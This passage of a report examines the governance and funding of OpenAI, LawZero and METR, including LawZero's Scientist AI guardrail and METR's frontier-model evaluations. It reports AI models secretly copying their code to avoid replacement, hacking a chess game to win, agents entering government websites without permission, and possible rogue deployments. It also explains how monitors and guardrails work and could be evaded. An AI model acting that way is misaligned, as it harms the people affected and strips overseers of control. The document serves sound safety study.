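On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors decided to remove him. They had the legal power to do so, and the investors had no vote.

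Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

There is only weak evidence that this was a fight over safety that the safety side lost. After a law firm reviewed the events for the new board, the board reported in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety.

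The employees' motives are also hard to determine. A planned share sale, which would have valued the company at about $86 billion and let employees sell their shares, was in doubt while Altman was gone. But many may have acted because they liked working for Altman or resented a board that would not explain itself. The directors had the right to choose the chief executive, but they could not stop the staff from leaving and taking most of the company's value with them.

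### The exchange of October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings is elected by Delaware's voters, but state law makes her the representative of a Delaware nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

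A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". By then the company had conceded the main point, announcing in early May that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The recapitalisation, an exchange of old ownership claims for new ones, closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI Group's purpose is the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity.

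Ordinary shares then replaced the capped stakes. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to the board's chair (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Those shares made up about 26% of the company. The foundation will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin. Microsoft's stake was about 27%, under a deal that also committed OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). Employees and other investors hold the rest.

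Whether 26% was a fair exchange for what the nonprofit gave up depends partly on the total return. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion, a figure invented for illustration, and the nonprofit to everything after that. If V is the total return in trillions of dollars, the nonprofit would have received V − 1 (or nothing, if V was below 1) under the old caps and now receives 0.26V. The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more only if V is below 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

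| Total return | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

So the new terms leave the foundation better off if OpenAI is a moderate success and worse off if it is an extraordinary one, though the extra shares would make up part of the loss. In 2019 OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. By that forecast, the nonprofit traded away the most valuable part of its claim. A charity might reasonably prefer the safer asset, and Delaware hired a financial adviser, Moelis, to examine the terms.

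### Who appoints, and who can stop a release

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. While it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lets the foundation remove directors, though it describes only the power to appoint as "sole". The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets, and generally to create new shares that carry a vote on directors. The foundation's board can give up the Class N shares.

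On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the effect on shareholders. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, where directors balance the two. The rule leaves room for argument about what counts as a safety question. Setting a launch date, for example, is a commercial decision, but it can also be a safety question if tests are unfinished.

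The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Jennings and Bonta made sure that the committee would remain part of the foundation. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. Its first chair under the new structure, Zico Kolter, could not sit on the company's board but could attend all the board's meetings and see the information its directors receive.

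The two boards can have nearly the same members, which weakens the foundation's oversight of the company. Delaware required that, within a year of the deal, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, not sit on the company's board, and California set a similar condition. Every other director may serve on both boards, and those who do must supervise the company on behalf of the charity while also helping to run it. To address this, California relies on annual training on directors' duties, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

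Bonta also secured a continuing role for his office. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors, and must pay for any experts he hires to review such a step. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and the company must publish an annual report on progress towards its mission. These powers are useful, but Bonta's agreement not to object relied on information from OpenAI, including its representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

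### What the foundation has given away

Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without a date for spending it. AI resilience meant practical technical protection against the risks of AI, similar to the security industry that the internet needed.

The New York Times obtained the foundation's tax filing for 2025, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces the main figures. The foundation began the year with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, more than the net assets of Harvard University. It granted about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year.

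That is 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had held its new shares for only two months, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants grew in 2026. In September it announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and in October $50 million for 163 community nonprofits, listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (2026), an article in the Chinese finance column 理财随手记, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants, apparently in the first eight months of 2026, and paid out several hundred million dollars. An AI wrote the article from public information, so these figures are a rough indication at best.

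If it is right, the foundation approved grants worth about 0.6% of its assets in those months. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not subject to the American law that requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, it would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

The dataset grants are a good example of a charity supplying a public good. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) argue that some valuable datasets never appear because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. This is the standard free-rider argument applied to biology. The community grants mainly fund local services, arts and journalism. Neither programme is AI safety research. Of the three priority programmes the OpenAI Foundation lists, AI resilience is the closest to safety research.

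### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who left OpenAI before the 2019 change and later founded a rival, xAI, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had turned a charity he helped fund into a business for their own benefit. In an early motion, he said that OpenAI might never win the attorneys general's approval. The judge denied the motion, as OpenAI (2026) noted in an April court filing, and the attorneys general later gave their approval.

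The trial took place in Oakland in April and May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026).

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the federal Ninth Circuit court.

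OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. If that is correct, other donors who give to a laboratory because of its mission, without written conditions, may have no way to enforce that mission later, whatever the outcome of the appeal. The attorneys general can still try to enforce it.

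### Did the constraint fail?

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. Critics make a similar point when they say that the nondistribution constraint stopped working once staff and investors held equity.

The ban on distributing profits still applies in the narrow legal sense, since the foundation owns its shares in the company and its directors can't pay themselves the proceeds. But Hansmann's reason for trusting nonprofits mostly doesn't apply to the company that builds the models, because its investors and many of its staff own shares and can profit when it cuts corners.

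The events of 2023 support the critics, although money was only one possible motive. The events of 2024 and 2025 support them too, in a way that gets less attention. OpenAI itself proposed to remove the nonprofit from its supervisory role, and two state attorneys general had to press for a different plan. The nonprofit form did help, because an ordinary company would not have had to explain such a change to them, but it helped by giving the states a reason to intervene rather than by making OpenAI restrain itself.

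Taylor had given OpenAI's reply before the deal. *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* argued that the new structure would let the company raise the capital its mission required and give the nonprofit a stake of more than $100 billion. On paper, he was right, and the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 were worth almost 1,300 times all the donations OpenAI said it had received. It is very hard to see how a fundraising campaign could have matched that.

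The foundation's wealth depends on the company it oversees. If the company's value fell by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Its committee can halt a release, but the foundation would lose heavily if a halt frightened investors. The directors' duty to consider only the mission is meant to address this conflict. However, funding cures for diseases is part of how the foundation pursues its mission, so even a conscientious director could be reluctant to halt a release. The foundation could remove most of the conflict by selling shares and spreading its endowment across many companies. It could do this without giving up control, because the power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares.

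### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. About a week later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This looks like the kind of situation the safety committee exists to handle.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press article, does not mention the committee. It attributes the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article therefore gives no evidence that the committee had a part in the pause, though the committee may have advised on it, or approved the return to training, without any reporter hearing of it.

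OpenAI's procedures also give the immediate decisions to employees. After an earlier pause, it introduced automated monitors that alert its internal safety, security and research teams. Fortune (2026) reported in August that those teams must stop the training run or test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. It is sensible to leave this to employees, since a committee of part-time directors could hardly meet in half an hour. The committee's natural job is to decide what the rules should be and whether the company has followed them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines published in late September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would give a committee something definite to review.

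Even a documented role in September would have shown little about the nonprofit's power, because the company's leaders wanted to stop and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. A veto matters when the company wants to release a model and the committee refuses. It could also matter even if never used, if staff hold back models they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish this from ordinary caution.

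OpenAI would face some of the same pressure even without a nonprofit. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, as a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for. Those rules also apply to developers with ordinary shareholders.

### Building models and studying them

Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs, so the nonprofit sold claims on future profits and came to depend on the investors and employees who held them. Any nonprofit that tries to keep up with the most capable models will face the same costs. It might find another source of funding, such as a government, or accept falling behind. OpenAI's experience gives little reason to think that a mission statement and a board with the right to appoint directors are enough to withstand pressure from the people who supply the money and labour.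 But OpenAI is only one organisation, its board crisis was unusually abrupt, and the board might have kept more of its staff if it had explained itself in 2023.

A nonprofit that only studies models is in an easier position in some respects. Its costs are much lower, so grants can cover them. It has no product launch that a bad result would delay, and no shares that would lose value if it published that result. Its researchers can still leave for companies that pay more, but they have less power over its board because they can't take a business worth billions with them.

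Nonprofit AI safety research still depends on developers for access to their models, and sometimes for money. OpenAI has paid for a mathematics benchmark built by the research group Epoch AI and has contributed to the Alignment Project, a research fund led by a British government institute.

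## LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory backed by donors and two governments

Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who took part in the Venice and New York statements, launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montréal, in June 2025. Like OpenAI, LawZero aims to build advanced AI. OpenAI's nonprofit paid for its computing by selling claims on future profits, whereas LawZero began with donations and later sought government funding. By September 2026, Canada and Germany had promised it up to C$300 million.

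### Why Bengio started it

Bengio changed the direction of his research in 2023, after seeing how fast private laboratories were moving towards artificial general intelligence. In *Introducing LawZero*, he gave examples of what worried him. One AI model learned that a new version would replace it and secretly copied its own code into the system where the new version would run. Another was losing at chess and hacked the computer to win.

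Bengio thinks the usual training methods are largely to blame. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which may also teach it to imitate human drives such as the wish to stay alive. They then reward it for answers that people like, which teaches it to please. He wanted a laboratory that could try a different method without having to sell anything.

Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, incubated LawZero and is now its operating partner. LawZero started with more than 15 researchers, according to its launch announcement (LawZero, 2025). Seven months later it named a board of six (LawZero, 2026). The chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, and the other directors are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila.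 Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, became the first member of a separate advisory council. Pisano has a mild conflict of interest because she helps oversee a laboratory whose operating partner she runs.

LawZero said in its launch announcement that AI "should be cultivated as a global public good". Like the New York declaration, the announcement applies the phrase to AI as a whole, where it fits badly. In January 2026 Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, described a narrower mission of delivering technical solutions for safe AI as a global public good. That is easier to defend, as long as LawZero publishes the solutions.

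### A system that predicts

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It has no memory from one question to the next, and its designers do not want it to have goals.

Suppose the training data include a story in which a robot begs its owner not to switch it off. An ordinary language model gets better at its task by learning to write such pleas. The Predictor would instead get a record of who wrote the story and when, and would have to explain why the author wrote it. Bengio compares the Predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

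*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Most text enters the dataset as a "communication act", such as "this author claimed that compound C lowers blood pressure". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter as facts.

A system trained on such records might learn only to predict what people say. To prevent this, the training procedure adds a hidden statement to every claim, such as "compound C lowers blood pressure", and makes the Predictor estimate whether it is true. If fifty papers, a patent and some translated leaflets all mention the effect, the simplest explanation may well be that the compound works. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other hidden statements that could help explain the records. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and users can read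 these statements as the reasoning behind an answer.

The Predictor's target is written as

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where y is the statement, x is the context, Dₙ is the dataset and P₀ is the prior, meaning the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from that prior and that data. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so the Predictor can only approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends on the evidence and not on what the answer will bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong.

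A predictor could acquire something like a goal because forecasts can change the world. For example, a bank might have a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, because depositors stay calm, and a 90% chance if the published forecast is 90%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct. If trainers rewarded the system for how accurate its forecasts turned out to be, it could learn to steer the world towards whatever was easiest to predict.

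Bengio and colleagues therefore require "consequence-invariant" training. The trainers use a fixed dataset and never favour one version of the Predictor because of what its published predictions caused. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate software chooses among them using rules that people can inspect, such as picking the least harmful one.

### Blocking a software patch

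One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents that other people have built. Bengio's 2025 rule for the guardrail was to reject an action likely to cause harm. The 2026 version compares the risk of taking the action with the risk of not taking it.

*AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI in a wider set of safeguards, has an agent propose to install a software patch. Suppose the harm in question is the failure of a hospital's records system. The Predictor puts the chance of that at 2% if the agent installs the patch and 0.5% if it doesn't. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The guardrail converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and takes the difference:

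- with the patch, ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89;
- without it, ln(0.005/0.995) ≈ −5.29;
- the increase is about 1.40.

The guardrail blocks the patch if the operator has set the threshold, α, at 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds. Another patch that raised the chance from 0.5% to 0.6% would add only 0.18, so the guardrail would allow it.

Because the rule uses log-odds, it is strict about rare harms and lenient about common ones. An action that raises a risk from 0.01% to 0.03% adds 1.10 to the log-odds, so the guardrail blocks it. An action that raises a risk from 30% to 35% adds only 0.23 and passes, even though it increases the probability of harm by 250 times as much. This is reasonable for catastrophes, which start out improbable, but for everyday harms an operator would probably also want a limit on the absolute risk.

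Small increases can also accumulate. If the agent installs twenty patches and each adds 0.18, every patch passes, but the chance of failure rises from 0.5% to about 16%. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, A_safe, on the risk added over the whole period of use. But the guardrail checks only one release at a time, so the designers have to choose α low enough to stay within A_safe even with a perfectly honest Predictor.

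The scheme also needs a safe way to do nothing. If criminals are already exploiting the hole that the patch would close, withholding the patch is dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice, and accept that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

Whoever runs the agent will presumably set the threshold, α. If the guardrail blocks profitable actions, a company has a reason to raise α, and LawZero has no power to prevent that.

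### What the safety case proves

LawZero released the paper by Bengio and colleagues in July 2026 with an announcement titled *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, and called it a formal safety case. The Venice signatories wanted developers to present a safety case for each highly capable model, while LawZero's is for a design. For example, the paper sets requirements for preparing the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm.

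The danger it addresses is a Predictor that seems accurate but underestimates the harm from certain actions, so that the guardrail lets them through. Bengio and colleagues argue that a serious disaster would usually take many such errors, all favouring the same plan. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

All the networks that training could begin from are sorted into narrow bands by how well they fit the training objective, and R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

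The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, and Bengio and colleagues call it an algebraic bound. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small.

They argue that R_shell is small because dangerous errors have to be coordinated. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the guardrail misses thirty warning signs, and a poor Predictor misses each one with probability 1/10. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing all thirty is 1 in 10³⁰. But errors often share a cause. A Predictor with one badly mistaken belief about how power grids fail might miss all thirty, and the chance of that could be closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 10³⁰. So the argument works only for networks in which such shared errors are rare, and simple counting can't establish that they are.

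They argue that C_bad is small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world, so training does not push towards dangerous Predictors. This is plausible and is the design's main attraction. But networks that fit the data equally well are not equally likely to come out of training, which may, for instance, favour simpler ones. If dangerous Predictors happened to be among the favoured networks, C_bad could be large even though nothing rewarded harm.

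Bengio and colleagues also try to define mathematically what it means to have no preferred future. If the evidence does not distinguish between two futures, swapping them should swap the Predictor's answers and change nothing else. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and published forecasts influence its direction. A Predictor that satisfies the definition can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it can steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap, and that outsiders would find it hard to check the condition by watching a system's behavior.

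The case as a whole needs several assumptions, some for safety and some for accuracy.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Nobody has slanted the prior or the dataset | An honest Predictor reproduces the slant |
| Training never uses the consequences of predictions | The Predictor gains a stake in what happens |
| Facts explain the records better than people's habits of speech do | The Predictor reports what people would say |
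| Plain-language statements keep their intended meaning inside the system | "Harm" comes to stand for something else |
| The Predictor gets close to the ideal posterior on the questions people ask | The guardrail relies on confident mistakes |

Bengio and colleagues do not test the accuracy assumptions, but they suggest ways a developer could. For example, a developer could check that the Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated, or compare its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody made the claim.

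The theorem also does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, attackers who plant instructions in its input, several Predictors acting on one another, agents that developers build on top of a Predictor, or hazards that the data do not reveal. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections that they selected themselves. The most familiar is that almost any goal, including accurate prediction, gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A good enough predictor might try to make the world more predictable.

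They reply that the Predictor would gain nothing by this. Its dataset is fixed before training starts, and its trainers choose among versions only by how well each performs on that dataset. Events after release can enter a later dataset as ordinary evidence, but they can't reward the Predictor that caused them.

This is a good answer for a single training run, but a laboratory does many. If the second version embarrasses LawZero in public and the staff change how they train the third, consequences have influenced which Predictor exists. Bengio and colleagues rule out selecting future Predictors by deployment outcomes, but it is hard to imagine an engineering team that never learns from its failures. This selection would be slow and weak compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each outcome, so it may not matter much. Funders who expect visible successes could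 make it stronger, however.

Another objection, known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is that a system's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. The Explainer partly addresses this because it has to put its reasons into words, and the training objective penalises chains of reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold information it never puts into words. They argue that a hidden goal would have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong answers to do damage, and that such patterns are rare. This argument therefore depends on the same two numbers as the theorem.

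A more practical worry is that the Predictor may answer questions about what is true with what people say. Most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims and opinions, so the Predictor would have few confirmed facts to learn from about, say, office politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has to estimate whether each recorded claim is true, which gives it practice in every field. But without confirmed answers to check its estimates against, it can learn to estimate badly, and the researchers accept that whether the approach works is an empirical question.

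Moral statements are harder to handle. The dataset can record that a person said "torture is wrong" without labelling the claim true or false, but somebody has to define harm for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to people. They write that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think theirs can be imperfect because the Predictor is never trained to pursue or avoid harm, and the definition only affects what the guardrail blocks. However, an untrusted agent whose actions the guardrail checks may be optimising hard, and it could look for harmful actions that the definition leaves out.

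### Who has paid

LawZero had raised US$30 million when it launched, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The early donors included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. Some of them also fund a good deal of other AI safety research.

In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount but said that the grant brought its total funding to over US$35 million (LawZero, 2025). Allowing for rounding, the grant was probably about US$5 million or less.

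LawZero was also talking to the Canadian government. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the federal government had promised support, though LawZero couldn't yet say how much it wanted. In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The declaration named research like LawZero's as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

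In July 2026 the chip designer NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. The announcement gave no quantity or value. NVIDIA profits from the AI boom that Bengio wants to make safer, so this gift deserves at least as much scrutiny as the charitable grants.

The largest commitment came on 16 September 2026, when LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Germany will provide half, or €100 million, for research at a new German site, according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*. LawZero will open an office in Berlin. It will also set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C, as Riehl (2026) reported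 in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

That headline slightly overstates the news. LawZero's wording was "up to" C$300 million, so the two governments could pay less without breaking the promise.

If Canada and Germany pay their pledge in full, LawZero will have raised well over the $130.5 million in donations that OpenAI says it received. Governments can evidently ease the shortage of money that pushed OpenAI towards investors. But costs have risen greatly since then. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which, though spread over years, is more than a thousand times the two governments' pledge.

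The comparison matters because a guardrail must foresee the consequences of an agent's actions. Bengio and colleagues say that a Predictor could match the predictive power of a standard language model with the same architecture, data and computing power. A Predictor able to check the most capable agents might therefore need about as much computing power as those agents did. It may need less, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but that doesn't justify assuming that a thousandth would be enough. C$300 million seems enough to test whether the design works at a moderate size. A company or a group of states would then probably have to pay for the full version.

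### Insulated from whom

At its launch, LawZero said it was structured as a nonprofit to ensure it was "insulated from market and government pressures", which it thought could compromise AI safety. By December 2026, LawZero claimed insulation only from market pressures on its home page, and thanked "generous donors and government partners" for making that possible.

The newer wording is more accurate, because the governments' pledge would make up more than four-fifths of the total when added to the about US$35 million LawZero had raised by August 2025. As a nonprofit, LawZero has no shareholders, but governments can still influence it through their funding.

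Having two governments as funders helps a little, because if one lost interest after an election, the other would still be paying. But Germany's money is for work at the German site, so if Germany withdrew, LawZero could not simply spread the loss across the laboratory.

Government pressure on LawZero is more likely to come from the two governments' public backing of one design, Scientist AI, than from instructions about which theorems to prove. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the design an alternative to potentially uncontrollable autonomous agents. If LawZero's researchers found in 2028 that it did not work, the finding would be valuable to everyone but very awkward for the ministers who had funded it. It would also disappoint Bengio, since the laboratory exists to pursue his idea. An early public commitment to report failures, with tests that outsiders agreed on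 in advance, would do more for LawZero's credibility than the word "insulated".

LawZero depends less on AI companies. It can develop its own system without asking a developer for access to an unreleased model, and a finding that embarrassed OpenAI or Anthropic would not obviously cost it income. It would still need AI companies' cooperation to put a guardrail around their agents.

### Sovereign money for a global good

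Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that the funding would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity" and that Canada would build AI "on Canadian terms". In this debate, "sovereign" AI is AI that a country controls itself, so foreign companies and governments can't cut off access to it, which seems like the opposite of a global public good.

The two conflict less than they seem to. Data centres and researchers have to be in some country, but that country can keep control of its computers and still give away what scientists learn on them. Countries have paid for global goods out of self-interest before. The United States built GPS for its armed forces, and people all over the world now use its signals free of charge. Finding a new way to build safe AI is also a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough for everybody, so it makes some sense for two countries to concentrate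 their money on one laboratory. Solomon himself said that no country could take on such a project alone.

Sovereign computing could even support LawZero's independence. A laboratory that rents its computers from a big American cloud company depends on a business with large investments in the AI systems that LawZero criticises. Moving to Canadian data centres reduces that dependence, although the laboratory would still need chips.

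The conflict becomes real once LawZero produces a valuable result. The Canadian government described the alliance with Germany in February as a way to deliver "real capability and shared economic benefit", and a government gets more economic benefit from a technology that others have to buy. The AFP report gives the size and location of the German contribution but does not mention ownership or publication of LawZero's results. Canada and Germany will have paid for a global public good if LawZero owns the results and must publish its methods, but for a club good shared only by the two of them if they can keep the methods for their own industries.

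LawZero's theory is already public, so anyone can use or criticise it. Whether to release the trained system will be a harder decision. A Predictor that can forecast the harm from a proposed cyberattack can also help an attacker compare plans. Bengio and colleagues leave such misuse outside their safety case, and they note that somebody could use the Predictor as part of an agent. LawZero might therefore have good reasons to publish its methods, training code and test results but keep the weights of a powerful Predictor closed and let outsiders query it under supervision.

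Withholding the weights would leave poorer countries depending on LawZero, or on its funders, for access. It would also be hard for outsiders to tell whether the reason was safety or national advantage. Written terms agreed before the system exists would help, particularly if they let someone other than the two governments decide when a release is too dangerous.

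## METR and the independence of outside evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It wants to know whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. LawZero can do most of its research on its own system, but METR builds no models and has to study the ones companies have built. It takes no money from those companies but needs their permission to examine anything they have not released.

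### Where METR's money comes from

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a Californian nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team reported on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and became a separate organisation under its present name that December. It also devised a scheme in which a developer promises stronger safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability, and many AI companies have since adopted policies based on it.

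METR states on its website that it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" and that it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In an online post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier, looser policy that let employees donate if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of METR's funding. That limit was generous, because employees of AI companies often own shares in them and could lose money from a harsh report.

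METR accepts access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they amount to a subsidy. This is less worrying than cash would be, since METR could spend donors' money on tokens for a public model if a company stopped giving them away, though it couldn't do so for an unreleased model.

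Donations pay for nearly everything else. METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who backs that fund, led an early investment round in Anthropic, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter essay. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help.

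In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With that much money from so many sources, it could probably survive losing any one donor, which is true of few research nonprofits.

### Four decisions for the company

A developer can refuse to let outsiders test an unreleased model, so it has the final say over which model they test, when they test it, what else they may see, and who reads their report before the public does.

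In early 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and set out the terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company supplied its most capable internal models, along with their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). An outsider has few ways to check that a company has handed over its strongest model.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR needs at least a week or two to run its standard measurement on one model, so a model that a company made available for only three days could not be measured this way. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

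METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR wrote the public report. All four companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This improved on METR's earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one very hard to stop.

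Any company could leave the pilot without public notice before it had approved the release of its information, so readers of METR's report can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Such departures could make serious problems look rarer than they are. Suppose that ten companies join a pilot like this, three have serious problems, and two of those three leave when they see what METR has written. The published report would show serious problems at one of eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true rate was 30%.

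METR openly acknowledged that all this affected its conduct. It relies on good working relationships with the companies, and this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That is a reasonable standard if METR applied it to flattering claims too, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

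### Time horizons

METR's best-known work, measuring models' 50% time horizons, needs much less cooperation. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can manage, not how long the model can run. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes.

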